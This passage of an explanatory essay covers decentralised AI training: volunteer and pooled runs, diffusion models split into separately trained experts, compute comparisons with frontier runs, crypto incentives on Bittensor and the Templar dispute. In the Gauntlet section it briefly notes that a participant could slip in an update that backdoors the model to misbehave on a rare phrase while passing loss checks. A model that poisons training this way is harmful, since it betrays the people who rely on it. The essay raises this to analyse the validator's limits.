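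Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster of up to 512 H200s. The model scored 90.8 on AIME 2024, according to *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025). The gain over INTELLECT-2 is little evidence of the cluster's effect, because the new model started from a different, larger model, Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters.

INTELLECT-3's software still ran generation and updating on separate GPUs, so the design did not rule out distant machines. The reasons for using a cluster were probably practical. The model's 106 billion parameters take up 212 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and sending them at INTELLECT-2's average speed would have taken about 48 minutes. In the cluster, the generating machines could switch to each new version as soon as it was ready, even in the middle of an attempt. The company had built its own network for pooled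 training but chose a cluster for this more ambitious model, which suggests that the difficulties of pooling still outweighed its benefits. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger distributed runs, and this may be right. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI still listed INTELLECT-2 as the largest distributed run of this kind.

INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 also each relied on a model that another company had already trained. This kind of reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, because if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. A group without access to such a model would first have to train one, with a method like those used for Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B.

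## Training an image model as separate experts

In 2021, the year before Stable Diffusion came out, researchers invited volunteers to help train a text-to-image model over the internet. The model resembled OpenAI's first DALL-E, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text word by word. *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin et al., 2022) describes how they used ordinary data parallelism despite the slow connections.

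Their main solution was to make the gradient smaller. Groups of layers shared the same parameters, which cut the number of parameters about eightfold, from 1.1 billion to roughly 140 million, without reducing the amount of computation. Machines also sent most of the numbers at 8 bits instead of 32. Over a home connection of 60 megabits per second, a gradient of this size takes about 19 seconds to send, while the gradient of Stable Diffusion's image network takes 7.6 minutes at 32 bits. Fast machines processed more examples per step than slow ones, so the slow ones did not hold up the rest. The model was trained on 100 million captioned pictures from an early LAION collection. The team converted these pictures into short codes in advance, using a network that Esser, Rombach and Ommer had designed before latent diffusion, and volunteers downloaded the codes during training.

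The run lasted two and a half months and completed about 80% of its planned 31,250 steps. Besides the researchers, 37 volunteers contributed at least ten minutes of computing each, some of them through free cloud services. The resulting model drew realistic pictures for some prompts. For others, it got the style, textures and colours right but the shapes wrong, which Borzunov and colleagues blamed on the model's small size. They published sample pictures but no benchmark score. The run showed that volunteers could train an image generator together, though not one as good as Stable Diffusion.

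### One expert for each group of pictures

The volunteers' machines exchanged gradients at every step, and methods based on pseudo-gradients still need regular exchanges. In January 2025 McAllister and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Luma AI, proposed a way to train an image model at several sites with no exchanges at all during training. It has four steps:

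1. **Sort the pictures.** A program runs every training picture through Meta's DINOv2 network, groups pictures with similar results into 1,024 small clusters, then merges these into eight large ones. One might contain mostly portraits and another mostly landscapes.
2. **Train the experts.** Each site receives one cluster and trains a complete diffusion model on it, called an expert. The sites can use different hardware and work at different speeds.
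3. **Train a router.** The router is a small network that takes a noisy picture and estimates the probability that it came from each cluster. Its training adds about 4% to the total compute.
4. **Combine the experts.** At each step in making a new picture, the program multiplies every expert's estimate by the probability the router gives for its cluster, and adds up the results. To save compute, it can use only the expert with the highest probability.

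### Why the weighted sum has the same target as one model

A diffusion model has to estimate the original picture from a noisy version. Many training pictures could have produced the same noisy version. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average of these pictures, each weighted by the probability that it was the original.

Suppose there are only three training pictures, each consisting of a single brightness value: A is 10, B is 20 and C is 60. For a particular noisy picture, the probabilities are 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. The best estimate for a model trained on all three is

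0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 23

Now put A and B in one cluster and C in another. The first expert has seen only A and B, whose probabilities within their cluster are 62.5% and 37.5%, so its best estimate is 13.75. The second expert's best estimate is 60. The router gives the first cluster a probability of 80% and the second 20%, and the weighted sum is

0.8 × 13.75 + 0.2 × 60 = 23

The same holds for any number of pictures and clusters, because an average over a whole collection always equals the weighted average of its groups' averages:

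best estimate from *x* = sum over clusters *k* of *p*(*k* | *x*) × best estimate of expert *k* from *x*

Here *x* is the noisy picture and *p*(*k* | *x*) is the probability that it came from cluster *k*. A model like Stable Diffusion estimates the noise instead of the clean picture, but either can be calculated from the other, so the argument still applies. It also applies to flow matching, the close relative of diffusion that McAllister's team used, in which the network estimates the difference between the noise and the picture.

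The equality is exact only if every expert and the router make the best possible estimates, which real networks do not. It also holds for any way of sorting the pictures, even a random one, but when McAllister's team sorted them at random, the experts did much worse than with clusters of similar pictures. So separate training need not lose anything in theory, but experiments are needed to find out how well it works in practice.

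### Experts against a single model

McAllister's team scored their models by FID. To calculate it, researchers run real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. They then compare the averages and spreads of the two sets. With only one number per picture, the formula would be

FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the spreads)²

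The table shows results on ImageNet for a single model and for eight experts trained with the same total compute. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only if they come from the same test. The scores in the last column were calculated with CLIP instead of the usual recognition network.

| Method | Billion operations per generation step | FID | FID with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 308 | 12.81 | 5.58 |
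| Most probable expert only | 334 | 9.84 | 5.48 |
| Two most probable experts | 642 | 10.31 | 5.74 |
| All eight experts | 2,490 | 10.52 | 5.83 |

Using only the most probable expert gave the best score, 23% lower (better) than the single model's, and took 8% more computation per step. With CLIP, the advantage shrank to 2%, and the versions that combined several experts scored worse than the single model. The experts were probably at least as good as the single model, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on the measure.

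The experts still led on ImageNet after 800,000 steps, with an FID of 6.08 against the single model's 8.49. On captioned pictures from LAION, which are closer to Stable Diffusion's training data, the experts reached an FID of 6.48 after 200,000 steps, while the single model needed 800,000 steps to reach 6.52.

These tests matched training compute but not size. Each of the eight experts had 895 million parameters, as many as the single model, so together they had eight times as many. McAllister's team attribute the better results to these extra parameters. They did not test a single model with as many parameters in total, so the advantage may come from size rather than separate training. A group without a cluster would only need the experts to do as well as a single model.

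The number of experts matters more for pooling. When the most probable expert was used at each step, the FID on ImageNet was 12.54 with four experts, 9.85 with eight and 12.51 with sixteen. With sixteen, each expert processed only 16 pictures per training step, and McAllister's team found that experts train poorly on such small batches. A larger total batch might allow more experts, but the published results do not support dividing a model among hundreds of sites.

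For their largest model, McAllister's team trained eight experts with 3 billion parameters each, 24 billion in total. They based the network on a design that Esser, Rombach and others published after Stable Diffusion. The project's website says the experts trained for about a week on eight independent machines with eight GPUs each. The paper reports the training speed with 16 GPUs per expert and calculates that this equals six and a half days on one eight-GPU machine per expert. In total, the experts took about 416 GPU-days, before some further training on larger pictures. The team published sample pictures, and FID scores that kept improving with larger experts and more training.

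### Paris

The start-up Bagel Labs released the first model of this kind that anyone could download. *Paris* (Jiang, Seraj and colleagues, 2025) describes its eight experts, which have 605 million parameters each and were trained on 11 million LAION pictures. Training took 120 GPU-days on A40s, older Nvidia chips with 48 gigabytes of memory, or about 72 A100-days by the paper's count. The model scored an FID of 12.45 on pictures held back from training.

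Jiang's team compared experts with a single model only at a smaller scale. They trained networks with 129 million parameters from scratch on 3.9 million pictures, again with equal total compute:

| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| Single model | 29.64 |
| Most probable expert only | 30.60 |
| Two most probable experts | 22.60 |
| All eight experts | 47.89 |

Here the experts beat the single model only when the program used two of them at each step, which roughly doubles the computation needed to make a picture. With equal computation, they were slightly worse. Using all eight, the choice that follows from the mathematics, gave by far the worst result.

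Villagra, Roy and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models*. Using all eight experts was the most stable method, meaning that small errors grew least from step to step, so instability does not seem to be the cause. They argue instead that an expert gives poor estimates for pictures unlike those in its own cluster, and that averaging in these estimates spoils the result. In the released Paris model, the router usually picked suitable experts. When the researchers ranked the eight clusters from most to least similar to the unfinished picture, the chosen expert's cluster had an average rank of 1.54, compared with 4.5 for a random choice.

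They also found that the chosen experts' estimates were closer to the combined estimate than the other experts' were, but this is weaker evidence because the combined estimate is an average of the chosen experts' estimates. A perfect router would give unsuitable experts almost no weight, so the poor result with all eight experts suggests that the router's probabilities were also wrong.

One possible cause is that the router in Bagel Labs' image experiments does not receive the user's text. For a model that generates images from text, the equality in the previous part holds only if the router's probabilities depend on that text. Generation starts from pure noise, so at that point a router without the text has no basis for distinguishing a request for a portrait from one for a landscape.

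### Experts trained in different ways

If separate groups train the experts, they may prefer different methods. Jiang, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models*, combined six experts trained with flow matching and two trained to estimate the noise, as Stable Diffusion was. A noisy picture is a mixture, *x* = α × picture + σ × noise, in which the program knows α and σ. It can therefore convert a noise estimate into the form the other six experts use:

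picture = (*x* − σ × noise) / α

difference = noise − picture

When the picture is almost pure noise, α is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors. Jiang's team limited these errors with hand-chosen caps and found that the converted experts worked best in the later steps, when little noise remains.

The mixed group scored a slightly better FID than the uniform group of eight flow-matching experts, 11.88 against 12.45. Changing two image-generation settings moved the mixed group's own score from 15.09 to 11.88, so its small advantage may not hold under other settings. Its images for the same prompt also varied slightly more, but the increase was much smaller than the usual differences between prompts. The experiment is better evidence that such experts can work together than that mixing them improves the images.

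Each of the eight experts trained on a single A40, and all eight could finish in about 15 days if they ran at the same time. Jiang's team put the memory requirement at 24 to 48 gigabytes per contributor. Good gaming cards would meet the lower figure, but the team trained only the router on a GPU with 24 gigabytes.

Both papers by Jiang's team state that their method needed a sixteenth of the compute of McAllister's, 72 A100-days instead of 1,176. *Paris* derives the larger figure from 168 GPUs running for seven days, which does not match the 416 GPU-days of McAllister's largest run. McAllister's team did not name the GPU. Based on 416 GPU-days, Jiang's method needed about a sixth of the compute if McAllister's team used A100s, or about a fourteenth if it used H100s, counting each H100 as 2.5 A100s.

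The comparison also doesn't account for quality. Jiang's team estimated from McAllister's charts that the earlier models had FIDs between 5.5 and 10.5, all better than their own, but acknowledged that the scores are not directly comparable. McAllister's smaller LAION experiment, which reached 6.48, is a closer match. Its experts used the same batch size as Jiang's, 128 pictures each, but trained for 200,000 steps instead of 500,000. They were about one and a half times as large, so the experiment probably took about 60% as much compute as Jiang's. The claimed saving in compute is therefore doubtful, but the saving in data is real, because McAllister's experiment used 14 times as many different pictures.

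### Comparison with Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's 150,000 A100-hours equal 6,250 A100-days, 87 times the figure for Paris. The projects differ in much more than where the GPUs were:

| | Stable Diffusion v1 | McAllister's largest model | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6,250 A100-days | About 416 GPU-days, type unstated | 120 A40-days (about 72 A100-days) |
| Hardware | 256 A100s in one cluster | Equivalent to eight separate machines with eight GPUs each | One A40 per expert |
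| Parameters | 860 million | 24 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Training pictures | English part of LAION-5B (2.3 billion) | 154 million | 11 million |
| Picture size in pixels | Mostly 512 × 512 | 256 × 256, then up to 1,280 × 720 | 256 × 256 |
| Ready-made parts | CLIP | Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a text encoder, DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, CLIP, DINOv2, an ImageNet model |

Most of the 87-fold difference comes from Paris doing less training. Going by the settings in the 2026 paper, its eight experts processed about 512 million images in total, counting repeats. Stable Diffusion's training covered 2.8 billion images across all the versions on the CompVis model card, and most of those images had four times the area. Measured by total image area, that is 19 times as much as for Paris. The remaining factor of four or five presumably reflects Paris's more efficient network and better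 use of hardware.

Paris is closer in scale to the Munich group's single-GPU text-to-image model, which processed about half as many pictures of the same size. A project this small does not need scattered hardware, because eight A40s fit in a single server. Sehwag and colleagues trained their model on one machine with even less compute, equivalent to about 53 A100-days. Their FID of 12.66 is not directly comparable with Paris's 12.45, because the two scores come from different tests.

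McAllister's largest run is stronger evidence that separate groups could have trained a model like Stable Diffusion. If eight universities had each owned a server with eight A100s in 2022, together they would have needed 98 days to supply 150,000 GPU-hours. Ordinary data parallelism would have required them to exchange gradients more than a million times during that period. With separate experts, each university could have downloaded its share of the pictures, trained alone and uploaded the result once. An expert the size of Stable Diffusion's image network takes up 1.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which a home connection could send in about four minutes.

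Nobody had tested this method on large image models in 2022. DINOv2 did not exist yet, but CLIP could probably have sorted the pictures instead. If McAllister's results carry over to 512-pixel pictures, the eight universities would have had a model about as good as Stable Diffusion roughly two and a half months later than the cluster delivered it. That delay is shorter than the six to twelve months Mostaque said researchers waited for time on a public supercomputer.

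People with one GPU each could not have done the same. Eight people with one A100 each would have needed 2.1 years, and 256 people would have had to train 256 experts, far more than anyone has shown to work. Several owners could instead train each expert together by exchanging pseudo-gradients. McAllister's team suggested combining the two methods in this way but did not test it.

### What the method still needs

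Before training begins, one party has to process every picture and assign it to a cluster, though this takes little computation compared with the training. Jiang's team also trained the router on all the pictures. For private data such as medical images, McAllister's team proposed training the router on pictures generated by the experts, so that the originals never leave their owners, but did not test this.

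Separate training also makes the project depend on every contributor. If the site training the portrait expert drops out, the model has no portrait expert until another site repeats the work. In Covenant-72B's training, by contrast, the other sites could continue when one left.

Using the finished model takes a lot of memory because the program needs all the experts loaded. It may run only one at a time, but it can switch between them from step to step. At 16 bits per parameter, the 24 billion parameters in McAllister's model take up 48 gigabytes, while Stable Diffusion could run on a consumer card with under 10 gigabytes of memory. Paris's experts together need just under 10 gigabytes, not counting the router and the text encoder.

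McAllister's team showed that the experts can be distilled into one ordinary model by training a new model to imitate whichever expert belonged to each training picture. After 400,000 steps, the new model's FID was 7.76, compared with 7.82 for a single model trained directly on the pictures. Each distillation step used a quarter as many pictures as a step of direct training but also required the expert's output for each one, so distillation took about a third of the compute overall.

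Distillation is an ordinary training run on one model, so it brings back part of the need for a cluster. A third of Stable Diffusion's compute is 50,000 A100-hours, or about 260 days on one of the eight universities' servers. The universities could share this work by exchanging pseudo-gradients, or they could leave the experts separate, in which case few people could run the model at home.

Bagel Labs' low training costs also depend on other people's work. In the 2026 paper, all eight experts started from the same publicly available ImageNet model. It appears to be the model PixArt-α started from, which had trained for 7 million steps. At the usual 256 pictures per step, that is about 1.8 billion pictures, three and a half times as many as the eight experts processed afterwards. This head start helps but isn't essential, since McAllister's experts and Jiang's smaller ones learned from scratch.

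### Difficult prompts and newer models

FID does not measure whether a picture contains what the user asked for. Stable Diffusion's developers warned that the model did badly on prompts such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere". Neither McAllister's nor Jiang's team reported results on GenEval, which would have tested this.

Separate experts could have more trouble with such prompts. If one expert was trained mostly on images of cars and another mostly on images of kitchens, neither has had much training in drawing a car in a kitchen. A single model trained on both might combine them more easily. But the program can use different experts at different steps, which might help. Tests on prompts that mix clusters would be needed to show which effect is stronger.

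The largest experts so far are for video. In *Paris 2.0*, Rouzbayani, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained three experts with 11 billion parameters each and compared them with a single model of the same size as one expert, trained on the same clips with the same total compute. This time the router received the text. The experts scored 279 on the video equivalent of FID, and the single model scored 561. The experts also followed the prompts somewhat better, as measured by CLIP.

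The test used only three selected clusters of clips, at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. The three video experts and the single model all started from FLUX.1-dev, an image model that Black Forest Labs had already trained. As in the earlier experiments, the experts had more parameters in total than the single model. The team did not compare the video experts with any other company's video generator, and neither McAllister's nor Jiang's team tested their image models against the leading ones of 2026, such as FLUX 3.1 Image or Nano Banana 2.1.

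## How much compute could be pooled, and from whom

Better methods let distant GPUs train a model together, but somebody still has to supply the GPUs. The rule from the first section shows how much computing contributors to the pooled language models have supplied so far. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and processed 1.1 trillion tokens, so

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

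The largest run in Epoch AI's records is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a newer model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, but this is an outsider's inference.

| Run | Date | Training FLOP | Multiple of Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 (from its GPU-hours) | 2022 | 5 × 10²² | 1 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 1.2 |
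| Consilience (unfinished) | 2025 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 6 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 10 |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| Nesov's estimate for a newer model | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 26,000 |

Independent owners have therefore pooled about ten times the compute used to train Stable Diffusion in 2022. But GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 44 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark described Covenant-72B as a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

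### Is the gap closing?

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for frontier models, the most capable of their time, was growing fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year:

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(20 / 5)

Pooled runs would take five years to close a 1,000-fold gap. Epoch AI's own estimate was five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. By either estimate, pooled runs would not catch up before the end of 2030.

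Pooled runs in 2026 have fallen behind even this schedule. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest pooled run grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but growth of 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B would have produced a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, and nobody seems to have published one that large.

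Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes the early training of a 100-billion-parameter model, larger than Covenant-72B, using pipeline parallelism. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-centre setup. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised training run ever announced. That is true by parameter count, but the run used only 48 A100s, in five American data centres. At the 30% of peak speed that Macrocosmos reports, those GPUs would need more than three years to match Covenant-72B's compute.

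Companies' clusters have meanwhile kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, although developers now disclose so little that the latest runs are hard to check. The hardware is easier to observe. When Epoch AI made its projection, the largest data centres had computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 now has five times that. Running at 30% of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could do as much computation as the whole Covenant-72B run in about nine minutes. If pooled runs also grow only fivefold a year, the gap between them and frontier runs will stay at about 1,000-fold.

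### Connections or hardware?

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 sent all its numbers at 8 bits. Sending only a quarter of them, at 4 bits each, would cut the traffic eightfold, which would allow a model eight times as large over the same links. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the parameters, so such a model would take 8 × 8 = 64 times the compute. Sending updates in the background could allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute.

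Covenant-72B had seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 but was trained on only 10% more text, or 15 tokens per parameter instead of 100. The contributors did not have enough hardware to supply the compute that the higher ratio would have required.

The network may also have had less computing power than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI put its effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a 300th of a leading data centre's. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply a much lower speed. An average of 16.9 sites each processed 192 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, with 30 steps per round, or about 200 million tokens per 21-minute round. By the rule above, this equals 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a thirteenth of Epoch AI's estimate, so the data centre would be over 4,000 times as fast. At this lower speed, the network would take nearly two years to complete a run with 64 times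 INTELLECT-1's compute.

### Folding@home, Bitcoin and idle chips

To estimate how large a pool could become, Epoch AI looked at two networks that had already attracted a lot of hardware. One of them, Folding@home, uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it ran at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the total used to train GPT-4.

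This is a generous estimate. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay for Pluralis, Long (2024) gives a peak of only half that speed and notes that it was temporary, with normal capacity much lower. Folding@home's computers are also much easier to keep busy than machines training one model, because they can work on separate simulations without waiting for one another.

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to add transactions to the currency's public record, and the winners receive new coins. Epoch AI valued the miners' equipment and buildings at about $30 billion by multiplying the estimated cost of a unit of mining capacity by the size of the network. The same amount could pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The mining machines themselves could not train a model, so the comparison shows only how much investment a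 payment scheme can attract.

Long compared electricity use instead, which was far more favourable to pooling. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. That is some 70 times what would be drawn by the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines, so $30 billion buys roughly 17 gigawatts of Bitcoin mining and only one gigawatt of AI. Money is the better guide, since somebody has to buy the chips. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre at $35 billion, which is already more than the $30 billion for all that Bitcoin mining.

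A pool could also use chips that already exist. Epoch AI thought a significant share of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents might be idle for long periods. One per cent of that total could supply more compute in 100 days than Grok 4's training run used. Covenant-72B's contributors had about 0.002% of the total.

| Source of compute | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
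| Covenant-72B's contributors | 6 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| 1% of the world's AI chips, end of 2025 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 times |
| An AI site costing as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 times |
| Colossus 2 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 15 times |

Owners of AI chips have little reason to give that 1% away, because they could rent it out for about $1.4 billion over the 100 days, at the $3.75 per H100-hour that Sehwag's team assumed in 2024. The supply may also tighten, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

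From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that pooled runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold, and that rapid growth might last another three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, pooled runs would grow 5,000-fold in less than three years, and catching up in five and a half years would require them to grow 14 million-fold. Frontier runs could hardly sustain their own growth rate for that long either, since they would have to exceed 10³⁰ FLOP. The projected crossing date is therefore only an extrapolation of growth rates, and Epoch AI's doubt about the supply of hardware is a better reason to expect pooled runs to stay behind this decade.

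### What contributors get in return

Volunteers provide compute for free, but most have little to offer a large training run. Some volunteers in the 2021 image-model experiment, for example, used free cloud services. Owners of data-centre hardware can contribute far more. A single contributor to Covenant-72B brought at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which is nearly half the compute pooled for Pluralis-8B, including Pluralis's own machines.

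Covenant-72B attracted such owners by paying them in cryptocurrency. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, TAO. The network is divided into "subnets", each of which rewards participants for a particular task. On Subnet 3, then named Templar, people earned tokens for useful contributions to the model. Renting equivalent hardware for the 80 days or so of training would have cost around $2 million at Sehwag's price. Even with payment, the run ended at 1.1 trillion tokens of training text, a little short of the minimum of 1.2 trillion announced in Templar's *Checkpoint One*.

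Token payments let a project start before its model has earned anything. But their value depends on what investors will pay for the tokens, so a fall in the price can drive contributors away during a training run.

The rules for sharing rewards also affect whether people cooperate. In 2024 Bittensor's Subnet 9 paid participants to train language models of up to 14 billion parameters, each on their own hardware, with all the rewards going to the best model. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, report that this encouraged people to hoard their models, presumably because publishing an improvement would help their rivals. Orion-100B uses the replacement they propose, IOTA, which divides one model among the participants.

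A project could also offer contributors a share in the finished model. Long argues that the cost of training matters less than the model's quality, because the best model attracts most of the users and their payments cover the cost. A share is worth little if anyone can download the model for free, as with INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Pluralis proposes a model that no single party holds in full, which would avoid this problem because people could use it only through the network. The model would still have to be good enough for people to pay for, and Long leaves the details of incentives for later.

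### How Gauntlet scores strangers' work

Paying strangers invites cheating. A participant could send random numbers, copy someone else's update or try to damage the model. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to decide whose work to accept. Lidin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Each participant trains on assigned data and uploads a compressed pseudo-gradient to online storage.
2. A program called the validator checks that every participant is active and has an up-to-date copy of the model.
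3. For some of the participants, the validator applies the update to the model and measures the loss on a small sample of text before and after.
4. It combines these results with each participant's past record and selects up to 20 updates for the round.

The main score is

score = loss before the update − loss after the update

In the one-parameter model from the first section, which starts at *w* = 2, the first example has a squared error of 4. An honest participant sends a pseudo-gradient of −0.78, which moves *w* to 2.78 and cuts the error to about 0.19, for a score of 3.81. A saboteur who sends +0.78 moves *w* to 1.22, which raises the error to 12.67, for a score of −8.67.

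To catch copying, the validator also checks whether a participant's update improves the model more on their assigned data than on other data. It usually should if they trained on the assigned data. If the update helps more on the other data, the participant gets a negative score. The system also scales every accepted update relative to the median size, so that nobody can dominate a round by sending a very large update.

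These checks do not prove that an update is harmless. The validator tests only some of the participants in each round, on a small amount of text, so a bad update from someone with a good record could get through. A participant could also send an update that improves ordinary predictions while teaching the model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase, which the loss on ordinary text would not reveal. Limiting the size of each update gives less protection if one person controls several of the 20 places.

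The participants have to trust the people who run the validator and set the rules. They also depended on Cloudflare, the American company whose storage service carried all the updates. INTELLECT-2's checks, described earlier, gave stronger assurance, but they worked because a trusted machine could recompute the outside machines' results with little computing. Repeating a participant's training would take as much computing as the training itself.

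### What became of the Templar network

The dispute that split the network in April 2026 was about control. Most accounts of it come from websites with an interest in cryptocurrency, so the details are uncertain. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, published by the blockchain services seller BlockEden.xyz, reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced on 10 April that he was leaving Bittensor. He accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of holding centralised control and called the network's decentralisation "theatre". According to BlockEden.xyz, Dare sold about $10 million worth of TAO, and the currency lost 20 to 28% of its value. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* says instead that Covenant AI left roughly $10 million for the community.

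Steeves, who goes by Const, relaunched Subnet 3 as Teutonic within days. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* quotes his promise: "We are going to train 1 Trillion", meaning a trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would begin in the second half of May.

The network instead held a contest to train a much smaller model. It ran for 70 days, from 2 June to 10 August 2026, according to dendriteholdings' technical summary of the model, *Teutonic-I 10B*. Participants took the current best model, trained it further on their own hardware with whatever data and methods they liked, and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current best model only if it predicted the same texts better by at least a small margin, with high statistical confidence. The resulting model has 8.6 billion parameters, although Teutonic markets it as having 10 billion.

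The network no longer pooled training as Covenant AI had. Challengers won only 203 of the 2,163 duels, so the network discarded the other nine-tenths of the submissions instead of combining them. Under the rules TAO Daily describes, the champion collects all the rewards until a challenger beats it, the kind of scheme that Quinque and colleagues blamed for hoarding.

dendriteholdings reports that Teutonic-I scored 75.3 on MMLU, against 67.1 for the much larger Covenant-72B. It also acknowledges that nobody has reproduced the scores, and that the summary neither names the training data nor says whether anyone checked them for exam questions. The contest may be a good way to find better training methods, but the result gives no measure of how much compute strangers can combine.

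By August, the next model was still far short of a trillion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a 110-billion-parameter model that was ready for training but still had random parameters. It would use only about 7.3 billion parameters for each token, so training it on as much text as Covenant-72B would take about a tenth as much compute. There is no sign that the trillion-parameter run took place.

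BlockEden.xyz argues that the subnets' restart from public code supports the case for decentralisation. The code and payment system did survive the loss of the team, and Covenant-72B remained free to download. But the pooled training did not continue, and one of Bittensor's founders replaced the whole method within days. That lends some support to Dare's complaint, whatever his reasons for leaving.

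### The optimists' case, and what large companies can do

Long expects pools to grow step by step. A small pool could first produce specialised models, such as image generators for one field, and demand for these would attract more contributors until the pool was large enough to train a leading general model. He also expects pooling to save money, because computers in homes and offices need no central cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating costs, and owners could place machines next to cheap power, such as generators that burn landfill gas.

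The first steps are plausible, since several pools have already trained usable small models. Epoch AI also thinks pooled training could produce larger open models, somewhat behind the frontier. The savings are less convincing, because Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run, used servers that are normally kept in data centres and need cooling like any others.

A more serious problem is that large companies can use the same methods. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo. A company that links its own sites also has much faster connections and does not need to check for cheating. In its plan for a ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites, Epoch AI assumed links of 6 petabits per second, 100 million times as fast as the home connection in earlier examples. The fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the cost of the buildings and their power and cooling equipment.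 The computers would cost about $150 billion more. Exchanging gradients would add at most five days to a 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 100 times Grok 4's total.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can get enough electricity, because a network of sites has more breakdowns and needs more permits. But the plan shows that a shortage of power in any one place need not stop them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives another reason to link sites. About a third of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, and runs much longer than a year seem unlikely. Once companies can no longer extend their runs, they will need to add hardware faster. One way to do that is to spread a run over several clusters, as Google and OpenAI have already done.

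Better methods can therefore make pooled runs larger without bringing them closer to the frontier. Pools would get closer if the leading companies ran short of money or electricity, or if there were hardware that pools could use and the companies could not. Gaming computers are the most obvious candidate, but their slow connections and small memories make them the hardest machines to train on. Idle data-centre chips would suit pooled training much better, but the same qualities make them useful to others, so their owners can usually rent them out.

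## What pooled training would change for regulation and market power

Many plans for regulating AI assume that anyone who trains a leading model needs a large cluster. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes another way of pooling GPUs, describes compute as convenient to regulate because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, a chip maker or cloud company can refuse a customer, and officials can count chips. Training methods and data are much harder to control because people can copy them in minutes.

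Pooling would mainly make training harder to detect, since a room with one or two servers looks like thousands of others. It could also leave officials unsure whom to hold responsible for a model.

### What the current rules count

The EU AI Act and two American state laws set thresholds in total training FLOP, so a model trained at twenty sites has the same status as one trained with the same compute in a single cluster.

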